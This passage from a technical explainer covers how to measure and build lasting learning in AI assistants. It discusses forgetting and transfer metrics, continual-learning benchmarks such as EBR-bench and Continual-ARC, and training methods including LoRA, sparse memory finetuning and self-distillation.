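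- **Remove the lesson.** If the system does nearly as well without the grammar book or the examples, it isn't learning from them.
- **Change the lesson.** The tester reverses one rule and checks whether the answers reverse too. A system that gives its old answers is relying on what it knew before.
- **Measure the progress.** A learner should start near the level of guessing and improve with each example. A high score on the first item suggests recall.

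The same precautions work for the client's assistant. Suppose she files invoices over £500 in a blue folder and the rest in a red one, but swaps the folders if the supplier's name begins with a vowel. No accounting textbook contains this rule. The tester teaches it to the assistant in four new conversations, with the memory feature off.

| Lesson | What the assistant receives |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction | The rule in two sentences |
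| Examples | Sixteen invoices, each with the correct folder |
| Demonstration | A screen recording of the client filing sixteen invoices |
| Feedback | Sixteen invoices to file, with "right" or "wrong" after each |

Each conversation should use a different rule of the same form, such as one based on the due date and the supplier's town. Afterwards the assistant files 20 new invoices without feedback. Half should come from suppliers to which the exception applies, and each half should have as many large amounts as small ones, so an assistant that learned only half the rule would get about ten right. Guessing would produce 16 or more correct answers less than 1% of the time. The tester also gives the same lessons to several people, because sixteen invoices marked only "right" or "wrong" may be too few for people to learn the rule from, too.

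If the assistant does well after the instruction but badly after the feedback, it can apply the rule but could not discover it. If it fails only after the recording, the tester can replace the recording with a written list of the client's actions. If the assistant then succeeds, its trouble was with reading the screen rather than with learning from what she did.

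## Checking whether a system improves with experience

Learning a filing rule from sixteen invoices takes one conversation, but employees also improve over months without losing what they already knew. Testing whether an AI system can do the same takes longer and requires three measurements.

- **Gain.** The system does a new kind of work better after some experience of it than it would have done without.
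- **Retention.** It can still do its earlier work after learning something else.
- **Transfer.** What it learned from one kind of work helps it with another.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that an immediate improvement on one task is not evidence of retention or transfer. A bookkeeper who masters expense claims but forgets how to run the payroll has not retained an earlier skill, and one who masters both but starts from nothing with every new client has not transferred what they learned. The paper also calls for adaptation, which it defines as revising what was learned when the world changes.

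### Why learning one thing can erase another

Catastrophic forgetting happens because the same weights in a neural network contribute to many tasks, so training on a new task can damage performance on an old one. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. While it learned the second set of sums, it lost nearly all of the first.

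A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,x_i$$

Here y is the correct answer, ŷ the model's prediction and η the step size. Both weights start at zero.

1. The model learns that the input (1, 1) should give 2. The two inputs are equal, so both weights rise together until they reach (1, 1), and the prediction is 1 + 1 = 2.
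2. The model learns that the input (1, 0) should give 0. At first it predicts 1. The second input is 0, so training leaves the second weight alone and lowers the first until the weights are (0, 1). The prediction is now 0.
3. The tester tries (1, 1) again. The model used to answer 2, and now it answers 0 + 1 = 1.

The weights (0, 2) would give the right answer to both questions, so the model had enough capacity to learn both. It forgot the first because training on the second example corrected only that example's error. If training alternated between the two examples, the error on the first would halve each time, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and the weights would approach (0, 2). Developers use related methods to limit forgetting. An assistant at work has a harder problem, because the client's corrections arrive one at a time and she won't repeat January's in March.

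A system with fixed weights can't forget in this way, but it can still lose an ability in practice if new notes or tools interfere with old ones. A tester therefore has to check retention whether or not the weights change.

### Scoring retention and transfer

David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced widely used measures of retention and transfer in 2017. The system learns several tasks in order, and after each one the tester checks its accuracy on every task. Suppose there are three tasks and guessing gives 20% accuracy on each.

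| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any learning | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After learning task 1 | 80% | 24% | 20% |
| After learning task 2 | 72% | 70% | 36% |
| After learning task 3 | 60% | 65% | 90% |

If R with the subscripts i and j is the accuracy on task j after learning task i, T is the number of tasks and b is the accuracy before any learning, the measures are

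$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}, \qquad \text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R_{j-1,j} - b_j\right)$$

Average accuracy uses the bottom row: (60 + 65 + 90)/3 = 71.7%.

Backward transfer is the average difference between each task's final score and its score just after the system learned it. Task 1 fell from 80% to 60% and task 2 from 70% to 65%, so backward transfer is (−20 − 5)/2 = −12.5 points. Task 3 is excluded because the system learned no tasks after it. A positive result would mean that later learning had improved the earlier skills.

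Forward transfer measures how much learning earlier tasks improves a system's score on a later task before it has practised that task. The system's score before practice rose from 20% to 24% on task 2 and from 20% to 36% on task 3, an average gain of 10 percentage points.

None of these figures is enough alone. A system that never learns anything has a backward transfer of zero, which looks like perfect retention. A system that learned each task to 71.7% and forgot nothing would have the same average accuracy as the system in the table, although the two have different faults.

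A product with a memory feature may learn from the test itself, so the tester should save a copy of the product's notes before each check and restore them afterwards, or use new questions and withhold the results.

### Separating improvement from ability

If an assistant's tenth report is better than its first, the tenth may have been easier to write. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by running every system twice on the same problems. The system keeps its experience in one run and starts afresh on each problem in the other. The gain from experience is the difference between the two runs' results.

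They then divide the gain by the room for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{experience}} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward in each run, and r_max is the highest possible average. If the fresh version scores 40 out of 100 and the experienced one scores 55, the gain is 15 points out of a possible 60, or 25%.

The benchmark has six long tasks, in software engineering, databases, radio monitoring, disease outbreaks, sales forecasting and poker. Each contains a pattern that a system can discover only by doing the work. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The labels are deliberately obscure. A column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars elsewhere. An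 agent that remembers these oddities needs fewer queries later, and its reward is the share of queries it saves. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and the format of some columns changes, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Two or three experts in each field checked that the task was realistic and that experience ought to help.

The table shows some of the results. Reward here is relative to GPT-5.4 with no experience, which scores 0%.

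| Model | How it kept its experience | Normalised gain | Reward | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with compaction | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model edits | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, a memory store with search | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.30 |
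| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad that the model edits | 9.4% | −0.2% | $13.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history in context | 6.2% | −5.6% | $15.20 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. The top results support this, but not every comparison does. Mem0 matched the full history on gain with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than the full history with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the differences are also within the margin of error, which was ±9 points for GPT-5.4 with its full history.

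A judge needs both columns because an employer would prefer the system that ends up doing better work, which may not be the one with the larger gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had a gain of 18.2% but a reward of only 3.5%, which means that the version without experience did much worse than plain GPT-5.4. The notepad set-up seems to have hurt the model's performance at the start, and much of the gain only made up for that.

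The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Even the top system gained little on the software, poker and disease tasks, and on the disease task it scored close to zero with or without experience. Claude Code gained 65.1% on the sales forecasting task and 43.6% on the database task.

**Stability and plasticity.** Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into two parts, based on when the task changes. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change, which shows whether old lessons still help. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, which shows how quickly the system picks up new lessons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable, while the full-history systems and Claude Code mostly did well on plasticity. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so most of its improvement came from repeating the same kind of problem and disappeared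 at the next change. Systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback.

These models date from spring 2026, and each task has only tens of problems, so the results are more useful for identifying the kinds of failure to look for than for judging what the leading systems can do in December.

### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether an agent improves at a single difficult activity. The agent repeatedly plays the first five in-game days of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, and can complete up to 21 objectives each time. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play these five days. Epoch AI chose the game because it needs little spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The agent gets the rules and a folder for notes, and is told that only its last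 few games count.

In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found no sign of learning, even over 30 games. Newer models scored somewhat better than older ones, but they did so from the start.

The details suggest why practice didn't help. A player loses cards to "fatigue", and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round and lasts 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards a round and lasted about 7.7 rounds, and they did not get better at avoiding the losses. Players also choose a deck from 32 broad types before each game, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. Although most of their games were set aside for learning, each model still chose the same type in at least half of them.

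Epoch AI then gave the models advice from an experienced player. They completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so they had trouble both finding lessons and applying them. A later guide with more specific steps helped more.

For its human comparison, the July report relied on one expert, who had completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports a fuller human baseline, run between 15 July and 15 August. Epoch AI recruited 15 people from the networks of the benchmark's creators, some of whom already knew the game. Two of the 15 dropped out. Participants earned $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores, and could play up to ten games in an interface built on the same game engine as the agents'. The best of them completed all 21 objectives.

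To measure an AI's gain, Epoch AI takes the model's better score from the last two of ten games and subtracts what the same model achieves when it has only two games and must do its best at once. Epoch AI can't wipe a person's memory, so for people it subtracts the better score from their own first two games. Those early games did not count towards the result, so a player who used them only to explore would have scored low and appeared to improve more. Epoch AI saw nobody disregard their score in those games, but the AI and human gains are still not strictly comparable.

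In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts at the game, according to a summary on Epoch AI's staff page *Benjamin Ou*. It had found a card that let a player skip much of the game's difficulty, which the best human player had also exploited. Epoch AI accepts that this was legitimate but now bans the card because it wants to measure skill at the whole game. The perfect scores are weak evidence of learning because they don't show whether Astra discovered the trick through practice or worked it out from the rules.

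By October, Epoch AI had reported gains of two or three objectives for several leading models, and five for Claude Opus 5.5 in one experimental setting. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou later named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so the change from July took about four months. Opus 5.5's earlier result seems inconsistent with calling these models the first, unless Ou is counting only the standard setting.

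This is the best evidence so far that a general-purpose system can get better at an unfamiliar, complicated activity by practising it. However, it comes from only one game, and the human comparison is based on 13 people. EBR-bench also does not test whether the models could still play well after a month of other work, or whether they would pick up a similar game faster.

The harness affects these scores too. When Epoch AI compared two limits on how long the context could grow before compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the lower limit and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. On a 21-objective game, these differences equal 2.5 to 2.8 objectives, as much as most of the October gains. An outside audit by Generality Labs in July found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise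 their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping useful notes part of what the benchmark should measure.

### Whether agents write down what will help

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) separates retention from transfer more cleanly. It uses the grid puzzles from the first ARC-AGI test, where the solver works out a rule from examples of a pattern being transformed. In this version, the agent starts with no examples. It can give up one point to see an example, and it loses a point for each wrong answer. If it fails after eight wrong answers, it loses its whole budget of 16 points.

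Over 200 rounds, the agent sees each of 25 rules eight times, with long gaps between some of the repeats. The grids are new every time, so the agent can't reuse an old answer, but if it remembers the rule it can solve the puzzle without working the rule out again. Afterwards the tester freezes the agent's memory and gives it 100 new puzzles that use the old rules, to measure retention, and 100 that use rules it has never seen, to measure transfer.

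The score is how much less of the budget the agent uses than a copy whose memory is wiped before every puzzle, as a percentage of what the copy uses. If the copy uses 50% of the budget and the agent uses 30%, the score is 40%. The table gives two models' scores on old rules.

| What the system carried forward | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes, as the harness normally keeps them | −1% | 25% |
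| Notes, with a request to save anything useful | 2% | 26% |
| Notes, with expert instructions | 3% | 74% |
| Every example it had paid for, saved automatically | 37% | 44% |
| A tested program for each rule, saved automatically | 65% | 81% |

Both models did worse with their own notes than when they kept the examples. The expert instructions told the agent to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, save it and use it again. These instructions helped GLM greatly. Qwen, a much smaller model, benefited only when GLM also wrote its notes, in which case it saved 34%. Lenton and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-6 Luna in three different harnesses. It saved nothing measurable with its own notes, but between 62% and 72% with expert instructions. A general request to save more worked in only one of the three harnesses, where it saved 42%.

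The saved files show that the agents failed for different reasons. GLM had written down a rule for every puzzle, but its harness loaded only six notes at a time and selected them with no information about which puzzle came next. The right rule was loaded on 40 of GLM's 154 return visits. In the same harness, Luna's notes lasted beyond the session only if Luna marked them as "global". The instructions explained this, but Luna never did it. In another harness, Luna's notes loaded every time but contained only general advice. From the scores alone, a tester would have concluded in all three cases that the system could not learn.

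People can reasonably disagree about how much credit the instructed agents deserve. They discovered the rules themselves, and a manager might well tell a new bookkeeper to write down each client's procedure. But the expert instructions also specified what to store, how to check it and when to use it, so someone had to know in advance what kind of lesson the puzzles would teach. The figures from a system's own notes are a fairer measure of whether it learns from experience unaided.

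Notes did not measurably improve transfer, with or without instructions. All the puzzles draw on the same library of 160 basic operations, so an agent could in principle have recorded the operations that recurred and tried them on new rules, but none did so to any useful extent.

Changing the weights did help. When Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen during the 200 rounds to imitate GLM's moves, it saved 57% on old rules and 29% on new ones. The saving on new rules rose to 40% with a second user, who brought another 25 rules. Part of the improvement came from learning to use the harness, which had confused the untrained model. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles with the harness and 31 without it. After training it solved about 50, so it must have learned something about the puzzles as well. The method needs a stronger model to imitate, which a leading system does not have.

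Most of these results come from small models and the easiest ARC-AGI puzzles, and some features of one harness failed to load during the runs. Stronger models may choose better notes. In the later EBR-bench, agents learn between games mainly through notes, and the results suggest that some stronger models now choose better ones.

### Losing an ability while the weights stay the same

Companies often add new tools to an assistant that is already in use. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tests whether this makes the assistant worse at its old tasks. It has 802 tasks in 17 streams, and at each stage the harness gains tools, written skills or specialist agents that the main agent can delegate to. Nothing is removed, so every old task can still be solved the old way.

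In one mode, the agent's weights and memory stay the same throughout, so it carries no experience from stage to stage and an ideal agent would have a backward transfer of zero. The worst result was −34.7%, after the harness had gained more specialist agents. A larger choice of tools gives an agent more ways to go wrong, and extra specialists need coordinating. For the client, the effect would be much the same as forgetting. An assistant that could produce her quarterly report in May might fail in June because somebody had connected it to a calendar and a travel-booking service.

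In one test mode, the agent may update its memory, prompts or code as it works. The methods that best preserved old abilities often made the agent worse at using new tools, and those that most improved its use of new tools often weakened old abilities. Average scores can hide this trade-off, so Salesforce Research recommends reporting old abilities and new tool use separately.

Notes can interfere with one another in a similar way. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that repaired faulty programs of several kinds and saved instructions for itself. An instruction learned from one kind of repair could interfere with another. Storing the instructions separately for each kind raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of 27 runs, the separate stores beat a shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated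 its memory by 0.055, so the shared memory was slightly worse than no updates.

### How a test of improvement can mislead

**A high first score may leave little room for improvement.** An agent that completes 19 of 21 objectives in its first game can gain only two, while a beginner who starts with four can gain 17. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible makes the comparison fairer but much noisier. Going from 19 to 20 would count as half the possible gain, and one lucky card could account for it. Ideally, a test should be hard enough that nobody starts near the top. It can also be too hard, like the disease task in Continual Learning Bench, where scores are so close to zero that they don't show whether a system learned nothing or was halfway to understanding.

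**The tasks may have nothing in common.** A system can then fail to improve even if it is able to transfer what it learns, just as a bookkeeper won't get faster at tax returns by translating poetry for a month. Asawa and colleagues therefore don't build sequences out of existing benchmarks, whose questions are deliberately varied and independent. AgentCL, a benchmark that Yiheng Shu and colleagues published in 2026, takes a similar approach. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), it uses controlled sequences of tasks in programming, research and language reasoning to test both memory and the ability to combine lessons from different tasks.

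Tasks can also have too much in common. If the same question comes back, a system can pass by repeating its old answer. Lenton and colleagues make this criticism of earlier benchmarks, including AgentCL, which draw on a fixed pool of questions.

A model may seem to learn from experience when it is using knowledge it already had. If the database task had used ordinary column names, a model could have guessed many of them. The copy with no memory would make the same guesses, so those guesses would not count as a gain.

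Comparing an experienced agent with a fresh copy can make recall look like learning. After a few questions, the experienced agent may recognise a well-known public database and recall its layout from training, while the fresh copy never sees enough to recognise it. The experienced agent's gain is real, but it could not improve this way on a company's private records. Using invented names and rules, as in the filing test, prevents this problem.

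**The copy without memory may be an unfairly weak baseline.** Some harnesses make a model perform poorly until it has experience with them, as with Qwen's grid puzzles. The tester should also run the model in the simplest harness that can do the job. If the experienced system barely outperforms the model in that harness, its gain has little practical value.

### Testing the client's assistant over several weeks

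A client has house rules for expense claims that she has never written down. For example, taxis count as travel unless a customer was in the car, and meals over £40 need a name beside them. Her assistant classifies receipts in batches of 40, and after each batch she corrects its mistakes without explaining why. It gets twelve batches of receipts, then twelve of supplier invoices, which share about half the rules, and then one more batch of receipts. A second assistant does the same work, but with a new account for each batch.

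Suppose these are the shares that each classifies correctly.

| Batch | Assistant with experience | New account each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First receipts | 60% | 60% |
| Twelfth receipts | 85% | 62% |
| First invoices | 68% | 58% |
| Receipts after the invoices | 78% | 61% |

The gain on receipts is 85 − 62 = 23 points. Comparing the twelfth batch with the first would give 25, but the new accounts also did slightly better on the twelfth, so that batch was probably a little easier. The transfer from receipts to invoices is 68 − 58 = 10 points, measured on the first invoices. After the invoices, the assistant's advantage on receipts was 78 − 61 = 17 points, so it had kept about three-quarters of its gain.

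With only 40 items in a batch, the 10-point transfer difference has a typical chance error of about 11 points, so a single run can't establish it. Ten repetitions with fresh accounts and new items would reduce the error to about 3 points. The invoices should come first in half of the repetitions, in case one order is easier.

The client could also change one rule halfway through the receipts, such as raising the meal limit from £40 to £50. A good assistant would make a mistake or two and then use the new limit without getting worse at applying the other rules. If it still uses £40 three batches later, it has the same fault as the agents in the database task that kept relying on an early belief.

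When the assistant does not improve, the tester can use its saved notes to help locate the fault, as in the memory test. If the taxi rule was loaded and the assistant still classified the taxi wrongly, the tester can supply a complete, well-written set of rules, as Epoch AI did with its strategy guide. If the assistant then gets nearly everything right, it can apply lessons but needs someone else to work them out.

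## Giving a system lasting learning: weight updates and written notes

Developers can make an AI assistant learn after release in two ways. They can keep training it, so that its experience on the job changes the model's weights, or they can leave the weights fixed and let the system write notes, instructions and code for its own later use.

| | Changing the weights | Writing notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
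| Capacity | Billions of numbers that need no room in the context window, but new lessons can damage old ones | A store of any size, but only the part in the context window has an effect |
| Cost per user | High if each customer needs separate weights | Almost nothing to store, plus tokens at every reading |
| Speed | Seconds to hours of training | Seconds to write |
| Undoing a mistake | Restore an earlier copy, which also removes later lessons | Edit or delete the note |
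| Privacy | Shared weights may reveal one customer's information to another, and removing a single fact is hard | Each customer's notes can stay separate, but anyone who steals the file can read it |
| Inspection | Mostly through the model's behaviour | Anyone with access can read the notes, though the model may not follow them |

The cost per user depends mostly on whether customers share the same weights. When they do, a chip can load the weights once and process many requests together. Separate models lose this advantage and need more storage. At two bytes per weight, a copy of even a small model with 1.3 billion weights takes 2.6 gigabytes, or 2,600 terabytes for a million customers. Notes of 10,000 tokens per customer would take about 40 gigabytes in total. But reading one customer's notes adds ten cents to each message at GPT-6 Astra's list price, or one cent at the cached rate, while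 a lesson stored in the weights adds nothing to the price of a message.

For plain facts, weight updates and written notes can work about equally well. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested the model Qwen2.5-7B on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent for it to know about. With the right article in its context window, the model got every detail right on 91% of questions. After training on the material with their method, it scored 89% without the article. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 100% and 98%. The comparison favours notes, because the experimenters always supplied the right article and a real system has to find it. Weight updates are probably more useful for skills that are hard to put into words.

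### Protecting old knowledge during training

Training on new material can cause catastrophic forgetting, and builders have several ways to limit it.

**Replay** mixes old examples with the new ones, as in the two-weight model that kept both answers when its training alternated between them. It works well, but each update takes more computation as old examples accumulate. If an assistant learns one new batch each month and repeats every earlier batch, it processes one batch in January and twelve in December, or 78 over the year instead of 12. The builder also has to keep the old data, which may include customers' documents, and a company that adapts somebody else's model usually doesn't have the original training data.

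**Elastic weight consolidation**, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples while it learns the new task. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

The first term is the error on the new task. θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, an estimate of how sensitive the old answers are to a small change in it. (Formally, it is an entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.)

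Suppose the new task requires the sum of two weights to rise by 1, and their importances are 100 and 1. The penalty is smallest when the important weight rises by about 0.01 and the other by 0.99, so the old answers hardly change. But the method treats each weight separately, so in the earlier two-weight example it would hold the second weight at 1 and never reach the solution that answers both questions. For a model with 7 billion weights, storing the old values and importances also takes 28 gigabytes more, at two bytes per number.

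**Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** leaves the original weights alone and trains two small matrices beside each large one:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix W in the feed-forward blocks of a 1.3-billion-weight model can have 8,192 rows and 2,048 columns, which makes 8,192 × 2,048 = 16,777,216 numbers. If B has 8,192 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 2,048 columns, together they have 32 × (8,192 + 2,048) = 327,680 numbers, or about 2% as many. The shared width, 32 here, is the rank, and a higher rank gives the addition more capacity. At rank 32, the small matrices for every large matrix in the model take up roughly 66 megabytes per customer. The builder can remove everything the model learned this way by deleting the small matrices.

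LoRA reduces the number of trained weights, but one update can still change the model's general behaviour because the added matrices act on every input (*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, 2026).

### Updating only a few memory slots

Sparse memory finetuning is designed to change only a small part of the model each time it learns something new. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model with a table of a million slots in place of one of its feed-forward blocks. Each slot has a key and a value of 1,024 numbers.

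1. For each token, the model compares a query with the keys and mixes the values of the best matches. It has four sets of queries, each of which selects 32 slots.
2. When a new fact arrives, the software counts how often the fact uses each slot.
3. It compares these counts with the slots' use in 1,000 batches of ordinary text.
4. It trains only the 500 slots most specific to the new fact and leaves everything else unchanged.

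The score for a slot is

$$\text{score} = \frac{c}{C}\,\log\frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

where c is the number of times the new material uses the slot, C is its total number of uses of all slots, N is the number of ordinary batches and n is how many of them use the slot. Suppose one slot gets 1% of the uses but also appears in 999 of the 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is about 0.00001. A slot that gets only 0.1% of the uses but appears in nine ordinary batches scores 0.0046, more than 400 times as high. The first slot probably helps with grammar or another general function, so training it could do wide damage. The 500 chosen slots hold about 0.05% of the numbers in the table's values.

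Lin and colleagues taught models with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time. They then tested the models on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, and scored how closely the words in each answer matched the correct ones. The score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

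This resembles a client's corrections, which also arrive one by one. But the models were small, and Lin and colleagues used a different training algorithm for the sparse method because it worked better with that method. The advantage shrank but remained when all methods used the same algorithm. Their model had also been pre-trained with its memory table. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* describes adding such tables to existing open models, again with less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning.

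### Training on what the model itself writes

A single sentence is poor training material. If the client says her financial year ends on 30 June, she also expects the assistant to know that the second quarter runs from October to December. A model can write out such implications and then train on them.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage, lists its implications and fine-tunes itself on the list with LoRA. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. During development, reinforcement learning rewards the lists that lead to the best answers, so the model gets better at writing its own training material.

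Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before it had access to the passage. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Training also on implications the model had written itself raised it to 39.7%. After reinforcement learning, SEAL reached 47.0%, slightly more than training with implications written by the much stronger GPT-4.1. When the model updated itself on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. Evaluating each candidate list took 30 to 45 seconds, so a round with 50 passages and five candidates for each would take two to three hours if run one at a time.

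These results are weak evidence for using weight updates in ordinary office work. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages the model could already understand when they were in its context window, so saving a copy of the passage would have been more reliable than training on it, after which the model still got more than half the questions wrong.

**Self-distillation** uses the model as its own teacher, and this is how Shenfeld and colleagues taught the facts about disasters.

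1. The model answers a question without help.
2. A second copy, the teacher, sees the same question along with an expert's answer.
3. At each token of the first copy's answer, training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

The training text therefore comes from the model itself, while ordinary fine-tuning trains it to imitate wording from another source. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B in three separate experiments. "Old" is the average on six tests of general abilities.

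| | Science: new | Science: old | Tool use: new | Tool use: old | Medicine: new | Medicine: old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

An average score can hide a serious loss in one ability. After ordinary fine-tuning on science, the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 35.3. With self-distillation it still fell, but only to 66.8.

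Training on a model's own answers probably has this advantage because it changes the model less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depended on how far a model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's. Reinforcement learning, which also uses the model's own answers, tended to find solutions close to the original model.

Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It also needs a model that learns well from an example in its context. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but better by four points at 7 billion weights and by seven at 14 billion. The trained model sometimes copied the teacher's habits, beginning an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

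Small faults like this may build up over a series of tasks. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a related method, SDPO, which gives the teacher feedback on an answer. After training on one programming task, SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. In *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues then trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn.

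SDPO learned faster at first. With a fixed teacher, it raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% in the original model. A version of SDPO with a fast-changing teacher collapsed during the third subject. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

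The two results are compatible because one measured forgetting after a single task and the other after four. Shenfeld and colleagues' own method retained three skills learned in sequence, but a job involves many more. Wang and colleagues' result is a good reason to test longer sequences before relying on any method of this kind.

They also found that performance often fell most on tasks moderately similar to the new one. It improved on very similar tasks, and mostly stayed the same or improved on distant ones. So after an assistant has learned to classify invoices, a tester should check how well it handles expense claims before checking how well it writes poetry.

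### Layers that learn while reading

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights as it reads, so the model doesn't have to keep every earlier token in a cache. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer that can attend directly to only the last 8,000 tokens.

1. The model reads 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it.
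2. The software uses the errors to adjust feed-forward weights in the last quarter of the layers.
3. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights.

A text of 128,000 tokens produces 128 weight updates, one for every 1,000 tokens. Each layer that changes also has a second feed-forward block that stays fixed to preserve what the model learned in pre-training. The original training includes the whole update procedure, so it finds starting weights that work well after such updates.

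With 3 billion weights, the model predicted text slightly better than a comparable transformer with full attention, and it processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast. But it found a passkey hidden in a text of that length only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. The weights had retained the general content but lost the detail. An assistant that worked this way might learn the style of a client's reports from a long file but forget her exact date format.

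*Titans* (2025) describes a memory module that also changes its weights while reading. It stores surprising inputs more strongly, measuring surprise by how large a weight change each input calls for. The results have been hard to check because, according to *Titans Revisited* (2025), the original came without code and left several design choices unclear.

These methods don't automatically make learning last. *ATLAS* (2025) notes that such a memory typically loses what it has learned when the software clears it for a new context, and therefore uses the term "test time memorization". To keep the learning, a builder would have to save each customer's changed weights.

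**Nested learning** addresses this by updating different parts of a model at different rates. In an ordinary transformer, the context changes with every token, while the weights never change after training. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones. *Nested Learning* (2025) proposed a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at rates between these two extremes. One block might update every 1,000 tokens, the next every 10,000 and another every 100,000. When new material overwrites a lesson in a fast block, a slower one may still hold it.

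Behrouz and colleagues tested the idea by having models learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on in-context learning lost most of what it had gained. Their model Hope, with three stages of consolidation, did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

The system can still forget when its blocks update at the same time, so it also has a "sleep" phase. In this phase, it activates unused weights and trains the enlarged network to reproduce what the smaller one had learned. It then generates and trains on practice material, or "dreams". In a repeat of the SEAL experiment, this raised accuracy from 31.9% to 48.9%, compared with 46.7% for SEAL and 35.7% for the system without dreams. Most of the gain came from the dreams, which suggests that choosing what to train on matters at least as much as the design of the memory.

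### When a network stops being able to learn

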